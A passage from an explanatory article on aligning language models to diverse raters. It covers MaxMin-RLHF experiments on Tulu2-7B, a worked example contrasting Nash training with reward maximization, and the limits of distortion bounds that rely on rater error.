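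Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on the seven-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to simulate the users. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. Across three pairs of groups, the policy trained on similarly imbalanced data won 45–46% of comparisons with the original model by the minority's standards. MaxMin-RLHF won 56–60%, and also did slightly better than the other policy by the majority's standards. The test used only 50 prompts and GPT-4 also judged the results, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

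### What the worst case leaves out

A stronger worst-case guarantee doesn't mean better answers to most prompts. Suppose that in the colour experiment's first group of raters, the three who put blue first value blue at 1, red at 0.6 and green at 0. The other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. At β = 4.6, blue beats red in 52% of comparisons and also beats green, so Nash training chooses blue every time, with an average utility of 0.6. Reward maximization has a weaker guarantee, but it chooses red, which has the highest average win rate and an average utility of 0.76, 27% higher than blue's.

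The bounds also rely on raters' mistakes to show how strong their preferences are. The model assumes that everyone has the same β, so users choose almost at random only when they care little. A group that answers carelessly would appear nearly indifferent, and its interests would count for less. If raters never make mistakes, β is infinite and the guarantee disappears. GLHF still did well in that setting, which is where the figures for the two small studies come from.

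Measuring distortion on ordinary prompts would require both comparisons and ratings of how much each answer is worth to each user, like the ratings in the coffee data. The theory of Gölz and colleagues treats each prompt separately, as the equilibrium theorems do, so it leaves out errors in generalizing from one prompt to another.
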